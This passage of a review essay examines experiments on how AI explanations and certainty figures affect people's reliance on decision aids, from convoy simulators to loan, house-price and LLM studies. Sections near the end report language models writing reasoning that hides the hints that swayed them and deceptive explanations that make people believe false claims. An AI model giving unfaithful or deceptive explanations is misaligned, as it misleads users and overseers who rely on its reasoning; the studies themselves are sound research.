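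Students trusted the reliable AI more and spent less time checking its work. The test statistics imply that trust differed by about 1.5 standard deviations. This is a very large difference, but groups of eight people give only a rough estimate. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, adding the reason lowered trust by about 0.4 standard deviations, and then adding the time of the report raised it by about 0.7. The tasks and questionnaires are too different for an exact comparison, but Vantrepotte and colleagues found a similar pattern in their dot task, where reliability affected people's opinion of the system far more than a display of certainty did.

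Explanation looks more valuable when the aim is to catch errors. In the convoy experiment, participants accepted 54 per cent of the assistant's six wrong suggestions when it gave no reasons. At that rate, halving the number of wrong suggestions to three would still have let about 1.6 errors through. When the assistant gave reasons, only 1.14 errors got through on average, even though it still made six wrong suggestions.

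That calculation probably overstates the benefit of reliability, because people check a better system less. Van de Merwe and colleagues call this the automation conundrum. The students with the perfect AI lost nothing by checking less, but they would have been poorly prepared to catch its first mistake. Even when reliability makes errors rare, operators may need good explanations to notice the ones that remain.

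### From one afternoon to months of work

The convoy assistant gave bad advice about once every 15 minutes. Systems fit for real operations should fail much less often. If an adviser makes 20 recommendations per shift and gets one in a thousand wrong, an operator who works five shifts a week would meet a mistake about once every ten weeks. A two-hour session cannot show whether operators would still read the explanations after seeing about a thousand sensible ones, each followed by a good outcome.

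Trust also depends on people's past experience with a system. In the second half of an experiment by Maille and colleagues, two groups used the same perfect AI. Those who had used a perfect AI in the first half initially trusted it more than those who had used a faulty one. Three sessions of at most three minutes each produced this difference. Months of work could have a much larger effect, and could make an operator's confidence depend far more on the system's record than on its current explanation.

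Experience teaches people when to trust an AI only if they find out whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 decisions and no information about which were correct. In studies that gave explanations without such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. With feedback, they tended to do better. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain this. Years on the job don't guarantee feedback either. An air traffic controller who accepts an AI's advice to turn an aircraft right sees it pass safely, but never learns whether holding course would have been just as safe and avoided the detour.

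Simulators also put operators under less pressure than real operations do. The convoy stopped while participants considered each suggestion, which a real convoy would not do, and no one was harmed when they chose badly. But a simulator is the only acceptable place to give someone dangerous advice on purpose. Researchers could invite operators who have used a system on the job for months into a simulator, then stage a failure accompanied by a plausible explanation. Airline pilots already return to simulators regularly for training and checks, so aviation would be a practical place to start.

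## Experiments on advice from decision aids

Simulator studies take a lot of time, and most have only a few dozen participants. Researchers can reach hundreds of people more cheaply by paying them to judge reviews, loans or house prices online with an AI's advice. These tasks are very different from an operator's job, but the researchers know every right answer, so they can see whether explanations make people accept more good advice, more bad advice or both.

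### The standard experiment

Participants work through a series of cases, such as loan applications. For each case, they study the details, see the AI's prediction and give a final answer. The researchers randomly choose which participants also see an explanation, and make sure that some of the advice is wrong.

In a two-stage experiment, participants commit to their own answer before they see the advice, and may then change it. In a one-stage experiment, they see the advice straight away. This design is closer to how many real systems work, but Cau and Spano (2025) note in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* that the AI's answer can then anchor the person's own judgement.

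The usual measure of undeserved confidence is overreliance, which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define as the share of wrong advice that a person accepts:

overreliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ wrong advice given

Someone who gets wrong advice in 6 of 30 cases and accepts it in 4 of those 6 has an overreliance of 67 per cent. With only six wrong cases, a single decision moves the score by 17 percentage points, so researchers average over many people. The score also depends on the number of possible answers. With two options, a person who ignores the advice and guesses will agree with half of the wrong advice on average. Vasconcelos and colleagues used a task with four options, which lowers that figure to 25 per cent.

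Final answers alone can't show whether the advice caused a mistake. Suppose the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI in two of the six cases, and switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one after seeing the advice in two of the other four. Overreliance is still 67 per cent, but the advice did harm in only half of the cases where it could have. Only a two-stage experiment, which records the participant's answer before and after the advice, can show this. Its drawback is that people who have just worked out their own answer may look at the advice more critically than they otherwise would.

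### Trust in good and bad advice alike

Well before the term "explainable AI" existed, researchers noticed that explanations can make people trust a decision aid too much. In three experiments that Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, students searched photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with help from an automated detector. They trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable, unless they had learned why it might err. Students who had learned this, for instance that a tree's shadow can look like a person, trusted and relied on the detector more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

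It is sensible to keep trusting a good detector after an occasional mistake. But the explanation gave the students no reason to trust a bad detector, because it applied equally to every photograph and so couldn't help them identify wrong answers. Rieger and colleagues tested an explanation of the AI's weaknesses that did improve performance, perhaps because people could recognise situations where the AI was weak.

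Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested placebo explanations, which are sentences that have the form of a reason but give no information. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, with a real explanation, a placebo or none. The placebo and the real explanation produced similar levels of trust, but with about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. The idea came from a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier "because I have to make copies". That empty reason worked only when the stranger had a few pages to copy, which suggests that placebo explanations become less effective as the stakes rise.

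A false explanation can do more damage than one that gives no information. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani (2020) built a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender, which their participants, who had legal training, considered unacceptable. They then wrote explanations that closely matched the model's outputs but mentioned only other characteristics that correlated with race and gender. Participants who saw these explanations were far more willing to trust the model. Their expertise could not protect them because the explanations hid the reasons that would have led them to reject it.

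Showing people the model itself avoids that problem, but it can make them less likely to notice the model's mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment, and some participants could see it while others saw only its result. People who saw a short formula could predict its output better, but they did not follow it more closely. Those who could see the formula were also worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload. Extra detail also made people less likely to catch errors in Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment.

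In many early experiments, explanations did improve people's accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at eight such tasks and found that the AI alone would have been even more accurate. In the apartment study, for example, people's price estimates were off by an average of $331,000 without the model and $232,000 with it, while the model alone was off by $200,000. As with the fake hotel reviews, people would become more accurate just by following a model much better than they were more often, so even a placebo explanation could have helped.

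Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered reasoning questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law-school questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and a certainty figure. Others also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the law-school questions.

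People who saw the AI's answer and certainty figure were more accurate than both the AI and unaided people on all three tasks. On beer reviews, they scored 89 per cent, against 84 for the AI and 82 for people alone. Adding an explanation gave 88 per cent, and explanations produced no significant gain on the other tasks either. Explanations led people to accept more of the AI's advice, which tended to make them more accurate when the AI was right and, on beer reviews and law-school questions, less accurate when it was wrong.

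Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people found its mistakes easy to spot, and they learned the right answer after every case. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI fail in obvious ways made participants wary of it, which weakened the persuasive effect of the explanations.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to counter that effect by explaining why the AI's answer might be wrong whenever its certainty was low. People agreed with the AI less in these cases, but they were not significantly more accurate, perhaps because someone who doubts the AI must still find the right answer. People still liked this version when an expert had chosen the highlights or written the arguments. On the law-school questions, 63 per cent of those who saw it found the AI's help useful, compared with 45 per cent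 of those who saw only the AI's certainty.

### Showing how sure the system is

Showing how certain an AI is is much simpler than explaining its reasons, and it produced most of the benefit in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested it on its own. Participants predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They followed the AI more often when it was more certain, so their trust tracked its reliability from case to case. Seeing the AI's certainty did not make their final answers more accurate. People who notice that the AI is unsure benefit only if they know something it doesn't, and these participants mostly didn't. Bansal and colleagues list the participants' accuracy as 65 per cent alone and 73 per cent with the AI, which scored 75 per cent by itself.

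An AI's certainty figure has to be accurate, because people follow it even when it isn't. In Cau and Spano's experiment, 288 people decided whether to approve loans, first in eight practice cases and then in eight that counted. High certainty more than tripled the odds that a participant would agree with the AI and made the decisions feel easier. But the researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was right in only two of its four high-certainty recommendations and in three of its four low-certainty ones, so participants relied more on the advice that was less often right.

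The participants could hardly have known better, because the instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 83 per cent, its score on a large test set, while in the experiment it was right in only five cases out of eight. The certainty figures were also not probabilities of being right. The low ones ranged from 9 to 43 per cent, although a coin toss between approving and rejecting would be right half the time. In Vantrepotte and colleagues' dot task, the figures were accurate and slightly improved people's choices.

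People also take a model's overall certainty as a sign of quality. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, showed 100 people maps of where two image classifiers were certain and uncertain, with example images from each group. Both classifiers had the same stated accuracy, but participants rated the more certain one 0.6 points better on a six-point scale. Of the 85 who explained their choice, 36 relied on the number of uncertain points and 29 on whether the labels on individual images made sense. People who judge by the number of uncertain points will prefer a model that understates its uncertainty. Participants who saw the maps were also no more satisfied or trusting than a second group of 96 people who saw plain accuracy figures.

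### Making the answer cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain, disputing the view that overreliance is simply how people behave. Checking an explanation often takes as much work as solving the problem. For example, an AI might explain its estimate of the calories in a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient. To verify the total, a person must estimate every ingredient, so many don't bother.

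In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people had managed alone in pilot tests. In the first study, half the participants saw only the suggested exit, and the others also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

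Without a drawn path, people accepted more wrong advice on medium mazes than on easy ones. The path made no difference on the easy and medium mazes, but on the hard ones it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit on the medium mazes too, so the path may have to save a lot of effort before people change their behaviour.

The other studies varied the effort and the reward separately. A path written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") is much harder to follow than a drawn one, and overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to use. It also fell when a correct answer earned more money. In the last study, people put a higher financial value on explanations when the maze was hard and when the explanation was easy to understand. These results make it less likely that people trust explanations blindly, and more likely that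 they skip checks they consider not worth the effort.

The maze task is close to a best case for explanations, because a wrong path always visibly crosses a wall. A list of the factors behind a loan decision gives the reader no comparable sign that the decision is wrong.

### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder for people to skip checking an AI's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where it means interrupting a doctor's quick judgement so that the doctor has to reason about it. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a healthier one that would taste similar. A simulated AI suggested what to replace, with an explanation. In one version, participants had to choose before they saw the suggestion. In another they had to wait for it, and in a third they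 saw it only if they asked.

These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately. Participants liked them less, though, and gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that forcing people to think also led them to reject more correct advice. This can cancel the gain when the AI is usually right. Cau and Spano mention later studies of two-stage designs in which scores may have improved because people agreed more with the AI, even when it was wrong, so asking for an initial answer does not guarantee that people think critically.

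Cognitive forcing worked best for people with a high need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Such designs may therefore mainly help people who would have thought hard anyway. Later evidence is mixed, and neither the maze studies nor Cau and Spano's loan experiment found that the trait changed how much people benefited from explanations. Compulsory waiting would be a poor choice for operators who must respond within a minute, whatever their personality. Asking for a quick judgement before showing the advice seems more practical, and it would keep the operator involved in choosing the action, which is important according to the agency theory.

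### Telling people whether the advice was right

In experiments with 1,511 participants, Daehwan Ahn and colleagues (2024) varied whether people could see how an AI reached its predictions and whether they learned how each prediction turned out. Seeing how the AI worked did not reliably raise trust. Learning the outcomes had a larger and more consistent effect. Neither improved the accuracy of people's own predictions much, so the extra trust brought only a small practical benefit.

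This experiment supports the importance of feedback, which Berger and colleagues could infer only by comparing different studies. It also raises doubts about whether explanations will make operators confident. A person who sees an AI succeed many times has good evidence that it is reliable, even without an explanation of its reasoning. Explanations matter more when people learn the outcomes late or never, as can happen in air traffic control, but in those cases people also have no way to discover that a convincing explanation was wrong.

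### House prices, car prices and loans

Newer experiments have moved towards ordinary financial decisions and a wider range of explanations. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested interval counterfactuals, which give a range instead of a single case. For example, a user might learn that the predicted price would have been above $400,000 for any floor area between 92 and 110 square metres, rather than only for 95, and so see more of where the prediction changes.

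The 236 participants estimated house prices with an AI's prediction and either no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. They then guessed what the AI would predict for new houses. Finally, they chose for each house whether to submit the AI's estimate or their own.

Only the interval group differed significantly from the group without explanations. It estimated prices more accurately and chose the AI more often. When the researchers hid three of the ten features of a house, participants in every group left most of the decisions to the AI, and the interval group no longer relied on it more than the others. This makes sense, because participants can't compare a range of floor areas with a floor area they don't know.

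The added reliance was probably beneficial on average, because participants tended to make larger errors when they trusted themselves. But it doesn't seem to have come from a better understanding of the model, since the interval group was no better than the others at guessing the AI's predictions for new houses. Röber and colleagues found a significant difference between interval explanations and no explanation, but not between the types of explanation, although they call intervals superior to the other types. The experiment doesn't show whether people chose the AI for the right houses.

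Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues report a less favourable result in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. They could revise their judgement after seeing an AI's recommendation, and about half of the participants also saw a SHAP explanation of it. The real model was right 98 per cent of the time, so the researchers altered its inputs until it was right only half the time. Participants received no feedback on their own accuracy or the AI's.

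On average, participants abandoned a right answer to follow wrong advice in 1.0 of the twelve cases and corrected a wrong answer by following good advice in 0.6, so the advice made decisions slightly worse overall. This is expected when advice is right only half the time, and it does not require any bias towards bad advice. People who are usually right have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. The same ratio would result if participants were initially right in about 62 per cent of cases and switched equally often whether the advice was good or bad.

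Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations make this worse through a chain of attitudes. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and gave it more of the responsibility for the outcome, and both attitudes went with accepting more wrong advice. For people with the same level of trust and the same view of who was responsible, transparency went with accepting less of it. In standardised units, the paths from transparency to wrong switches are:

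| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 |
| Through responsibility given to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 |
| Total | 0.173 |

The responsibility path is a problem for the agency theory, which predicts that explanations make operators feel more in charge. But the evidence that explanations caused the harm is weak. As in tests of the agency theory, the experimenters randomised only the explanations. Participants gave their ratings after the task, and those who had just switched to the AI's answer several times may have concluded from this that the AI was competent. Explanations raised perceived transparency by only 0.192, so their combined effect along all these paths is 0.192 × 0.173, or about 0.03.

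A direct comparison of the two groups avoids this problem. The correlation between having explanations and switching to wrong advice was 0.105, below the 0.14 or so needed for statistical significance with 200 people. This correlation corresponds to roughly 0.3 more harmful switches per person over twelve cars, compared with fewer than 0.1 more helpful ones. Explanations may have made these decisions slightly worse, but a larger experiment would be needed to confirm this.

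Evidence from loan approval does not identify a best type of explanation either. Cau and Spano compared four types: similar past applications, feature attributions, if-then rules and counterfactuals. They expected feature attributions to produce the most accurate decisions, but they did not. Counterfactuals came closest to improving accuracy (p = 0.015) but missed the threshold of 0.01, which the researchers had set to account for testing several hypotheses. Participants found feature attributions easier to understand than counterfactuals, but again the easier explanations were not more useful.

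In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025), which covers 242 people, Cau and Spano then combined some of these data with data from a hiring task. When the AI was right, feature attributions raised the odds of a correct decision by 46 per cent compared with explanations that described the model's rules or general behaviour. A merely persuasive explanation would have the same effect, so the results for wrong advice matter too. When the advice was wrong and had low certainty, feature attributions seemed to reduce overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increase it among people with a high need. That result rests on 133 decisions and only just reached significance (p = 0.041). It is also hard to reconcile with the finding that people who enjoy thinking gain the most from cognitive forcing.

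*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports the most encouraging result of the loan studies. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with explanations that users could query. But the study is also the smallest, with only 15 people across four conditions, so two or three enthusiastic participants could have produced the difference.

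### What participants had a chance to know

Most of these experiments count accepting wrong advice as a failure by the participant. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that this is fair only if the participant had enough information to work out the best answer. The paper was published in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*.

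Their main example is an imaginary experiment of the standard kind. People decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. They know that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, but not how often flights are late. Suppose that the AI is equally accurate for late and punctual flights, and that a participant has nothing else to go on. For every 100 flights, its warnings would turn out like this:

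| | 50 flights late | 10 flights late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings of a delay | 40 | 8 |
| False warnings of a delay | 10 | 18 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 80% | 31% |

When a decision aid warns that a flight will be late, people should believe it if half of all flights are late, but they should book anyway if only one in ten is, because most warnings will then be false. Participants who don't know how often flights are late can't tell whether to follow a warning. If researchers then describe the acceptance of false warnings as overreliance, they are faulting participants for not knowing something the experiment withheld.

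A certainty figure helps only if participants know what it means. "The model's confidence in its prediction" could refer to its accuracy on flights like this one, or to its accuracy when it predicts a delay for such a flight. Hullman and colleagues recommend stating the second explicitly, or showing participants enough past flights with their outcomes to learn the pattern. They also want participants to know how the researchers will score each kind of mistake, since booking a late flight and passing up a punctual one may not be equally bad.

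A review examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Thirty-nine had tasks with right answers, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best answer in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. Twenty-five did not do so in any condition, and four described their procedure too vaguely to judge. In 14 of the 39, participants received a flat fee however well they decided, which gave them little reason to check the AI's advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that how much people check depends on pay.

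A frequent problem in this sample was that the AI's accuracy during the task differed from the figure in the instructions. Cau and Spano's more recent loan experiment has the same mismatch. Participants who believed the stated accuracy of 83 per cent had good reason to follow most of the advice, but would score badly for doing so. Participants in the car-price experiment knew even less, since they had no reason to suspect that an AI they were supposed to use was no better than chance.

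Comparisons between groups remain valid despite this objection. Bansal and colleagues assigned explanations at random, so they can still conclude that explanations caused people to accept more wrong advice on two of their three tasks. But they can't conclude that those people were biased or careless unless they also work out how well an ideal decision-maker could have done with the same information. This matters for design because if operators accept bad advice for lack of a basic fact, such as how often conflicts occur, telling them that fact may help more than explaining the AI's reasoning.

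Even comparisons between groups require care, because one piece of advice affects how people treat the next. A participant who catches the AI in an obvious mistake on the fifth case may distrust it on the sixth, where it is right. *Evaluating prediction based interventions* (2025) shows that several plausible models of human decision-making include such effects, which violate assumptions behind the usual estimates of an AI's effect. Two experiments with the same AI and the same explanations could therefore produce different results just because the AI's mistakes came early in one and late in the other. Cau and Spano reduced this risk by showing the loans in a different order to each participant. Bansal and colleagues used the same order for everyone, which keeps the comparison between their groups fair but doesn't show how much their results depend on when the AI made its first mistake.

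## Experiments on explanations written by language models

In the experiments on loans, reviews and house prices, a model produced the answer and a separate method or a person produced the explanation. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces both through the same process, generating text roughly a word at a time. Users can ask why it chose one option and then why it didn't choose another, and get a fluent reply each time.

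These replies may not reflect the process that produced the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses "explanation" to mean details that support an answer, whether or not they reflect that process. Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, some because the responses included numbered steps or citations. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed, and one said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

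### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers usually add something that could sway the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that the user thought the answer was A. The hints lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, but the models almost never mentioned them in their reasoning and instead wrote plausible arguments for the suggested answer.

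The same thing could happen to an operator who types "I'm thinking of turning right. What do you advise?" The adviser recommends a right turn and cites the closing speed and crossing angle. If it would have recommended a left turn, with equally plausible reasons, to someone who preferred left, the operator learns nothing about the traffic from its agreement, even though the reply feels like a second opinion. Asking for advice before mentioning a preference removes this influence.

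Newer models have since replaced both of those. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write much longer chains of thought because this improves their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) planted hints in questions for two such models and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete.

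Another test gave much lower rates of unfaithfulness. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that repeatedly argues for yes on both must be making up reasons for at least one answer. This happened in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looked unfaithful most of the time on the test with planted hints but almost never on this one, probably because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models have far more trouble hiding a step when they can't do the task without writing that step out.

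Other researchers alter a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't depended on the altered text. How much models depended on their reasoning varied widely between tasks. Martin Tutek and colleagues (2025) trained models to forget individual reasoning steps, which often changed the answer. These methods may give different results about which reasoning is faithful. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes a framework for checking whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable. A single percentage for how faithful a model is means little until researchers agree on a measure.

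Operators can check the factual claims in a model's written reasoning, such as another aircraft's altitude, against radar. But a factor that the text leaves out may still have influenced the advice. Many products show only a summary of the chain of thought, and the summary can add errors.

### Longer explanations and stated uncertainty

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a language model's answer when they have only its text to go on. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions of up to professional difficulty, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 answers and estimated how likely each was to be right. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects.

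Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they measured this as the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter, relative to the other options. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer and recorded the probability it assigned to "true" rather than "false".

They measured calibration error and discrimination. To calculate calibration error, they grouped answers by the confidence people gave them, compared each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, a reader might give 90 per cent confidence to 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50 per cent to another 40, of which 16 are right. The gaps are 30 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 points. Discrimination is the chance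 that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, and they were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

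In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and in stated certainty. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest were one sentence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the one-sentence explanations.

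Steyvers and colleagues asked for three wordings for every answer, whatever the model's internal confidence: "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure". The wording strongly affected readers' confidence, which was highest after "I am sure" and lowest after "I am not sure". They then simulated a model whose wording reflects its internal confidence by keeping only the trials in which the two matched. In these trials, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

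However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When people overruled the model in those experiments, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39 per cent of the time. Like the participants who predicted incomes in Zhang's experiment, they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. An operator with a radar screen and years of experience usually has more information and knowledge to draw on.

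Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, which they did not test, why models write more confidently than their internal probabilities justify. One is that developers fine-tune models on people's ratings of their responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that once a model has written down an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it.

### Sources and contradictions

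Kim and colleagues followed their think-aloud study with an experiment on 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta gave an answer to each question and was right half the time. Its responses included an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. Participants never learned whether an answer was right.

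The last two columns of the table are calculated from the acceptance rates, assuming that people would accept the same shares of right and wrong answers from a more accurate assistant.

| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People correct if AI right in 50% | People correct if AI right in 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 58% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 66% |
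| With sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 65% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 69% |

People accepted wrong answers very often because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the rates themselves. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, whereas sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If the AI is right about half the time, sources alone work best. If it is right more than about 57 per cent of the time, adding an explanation to the sources works better, because people accept more extra right answers than extra wrong ones.

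When the AI was wrong, an explanation raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale, and sources raised it to 5.43. A designer who asked users only how confident they felt would therefore have missed the difference between explanations and sources.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but did not open one. More careful people may be more likely to open sources, so this doesn't show that opening one caused the whole difference. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate, but language models sometimes invent references, and an invented reference that nobody opens could make a wrong answer look well supported.

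People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves (70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent when the explanations were consistent). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes the share about half. Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions deliberately, so the answers to those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

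### Evidence beside the answer

Readers use evidence much more when they can open it without leaving the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to check claims such as "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics". An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty figure. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on, and 64 per cent of participants opened both for every claim.

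One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and certainty figure. Participants used the verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often participants used right or wrong verdicts, how confident they were or how much they trusted the AI. They used wrong verdicts 39 per cent of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32 per cent with an explanation of the uncertainty and 36 per cent with neither.

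Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let participants judge the AI's output successfully regardless of the explanation. That is plausible, but every participant had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it. Participants could also choose "do more research" without penalty, an option not available to an operator who has only a minute to decide.

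Some participants relied on the explanation instead of opening every document. In the group without explanations, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with explanations. Relying on the explanation saves time when it summarises the documents correctly, but fewer people would notice when it doesn't.

People who said they trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). Both correlations are weak, accounting for 7 and 8 per cent of the variation between people, and neither shows whether trust affected what people used or the reverse. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust led to checking. Reading the evidence could also have exposed mistakes and lowered trust. Sun's thesis reports the same experiment but describes the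 trust questionnaire as a measure of stated reliance.

Another result in both versions can't be right as reported. Across all participants, people who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43), but within each of the three groups they followed it less often (correlations between −0.17 and −0.35). Correlations can reverse like this only when the groups differ greatly in both their average trust and how often they follow the advice, and these groups barely differed. One set of figures must contain an error, perhaps in how the researchers scored the answers.

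Warren and colleagues chose the eight claims so that the AI's stated certainty was unrelated to its accuracy. The AI was right on two of the four claims with high certainty and two of the four with low certainty. Participants still used the verdict 63 per cent of the time when certainty was high and 47 per cent when it was low. As in Cau and Spano's loan experiment, they had no way to know that the certainty figure was uninformative.

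Explaining the uncertainty in words didn't solve this. In one example, the AI correctly rejected a claim that a windmill could never generate the energy that went into building it. The explanation cited a document's headline as evidence against the claim, then cited a fragment of the same headline, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", as evidence for it. An explanation that faithfully describes a clumsy process can look foolish even when the AI's answer is right. Some participants found these explanations contradictory and confusing.

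### Convincing reasons for false claims

A language model can generate an explanation for a false claim as readily as for a true one. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 complete the sentences "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for news headlines and trivia. They selected one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 56 statements. The two kinds did not differ significantly in length, tone or reading level.

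Each of 1,192 participants rated 20 statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw the AI's feedback and could then revise the rating. Half the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw the AI's reasons. Deceptive feedback with reasons increased belief in false headlines, and weakened belief in true ones, more than deceptive feedback without reasons. Neither distrust of AI nor a high score on a test of reflective thinking reliably protected people against being misled.

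*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the published version, reports that deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones did. Part of this difference may come from the limits of the rating scale. Someone who already rates a true statement 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point after honest feedback but down by three after deceptive feedback. The comparison between deceptive verdicts with and without reasons avoids this problem and is the stronger result.

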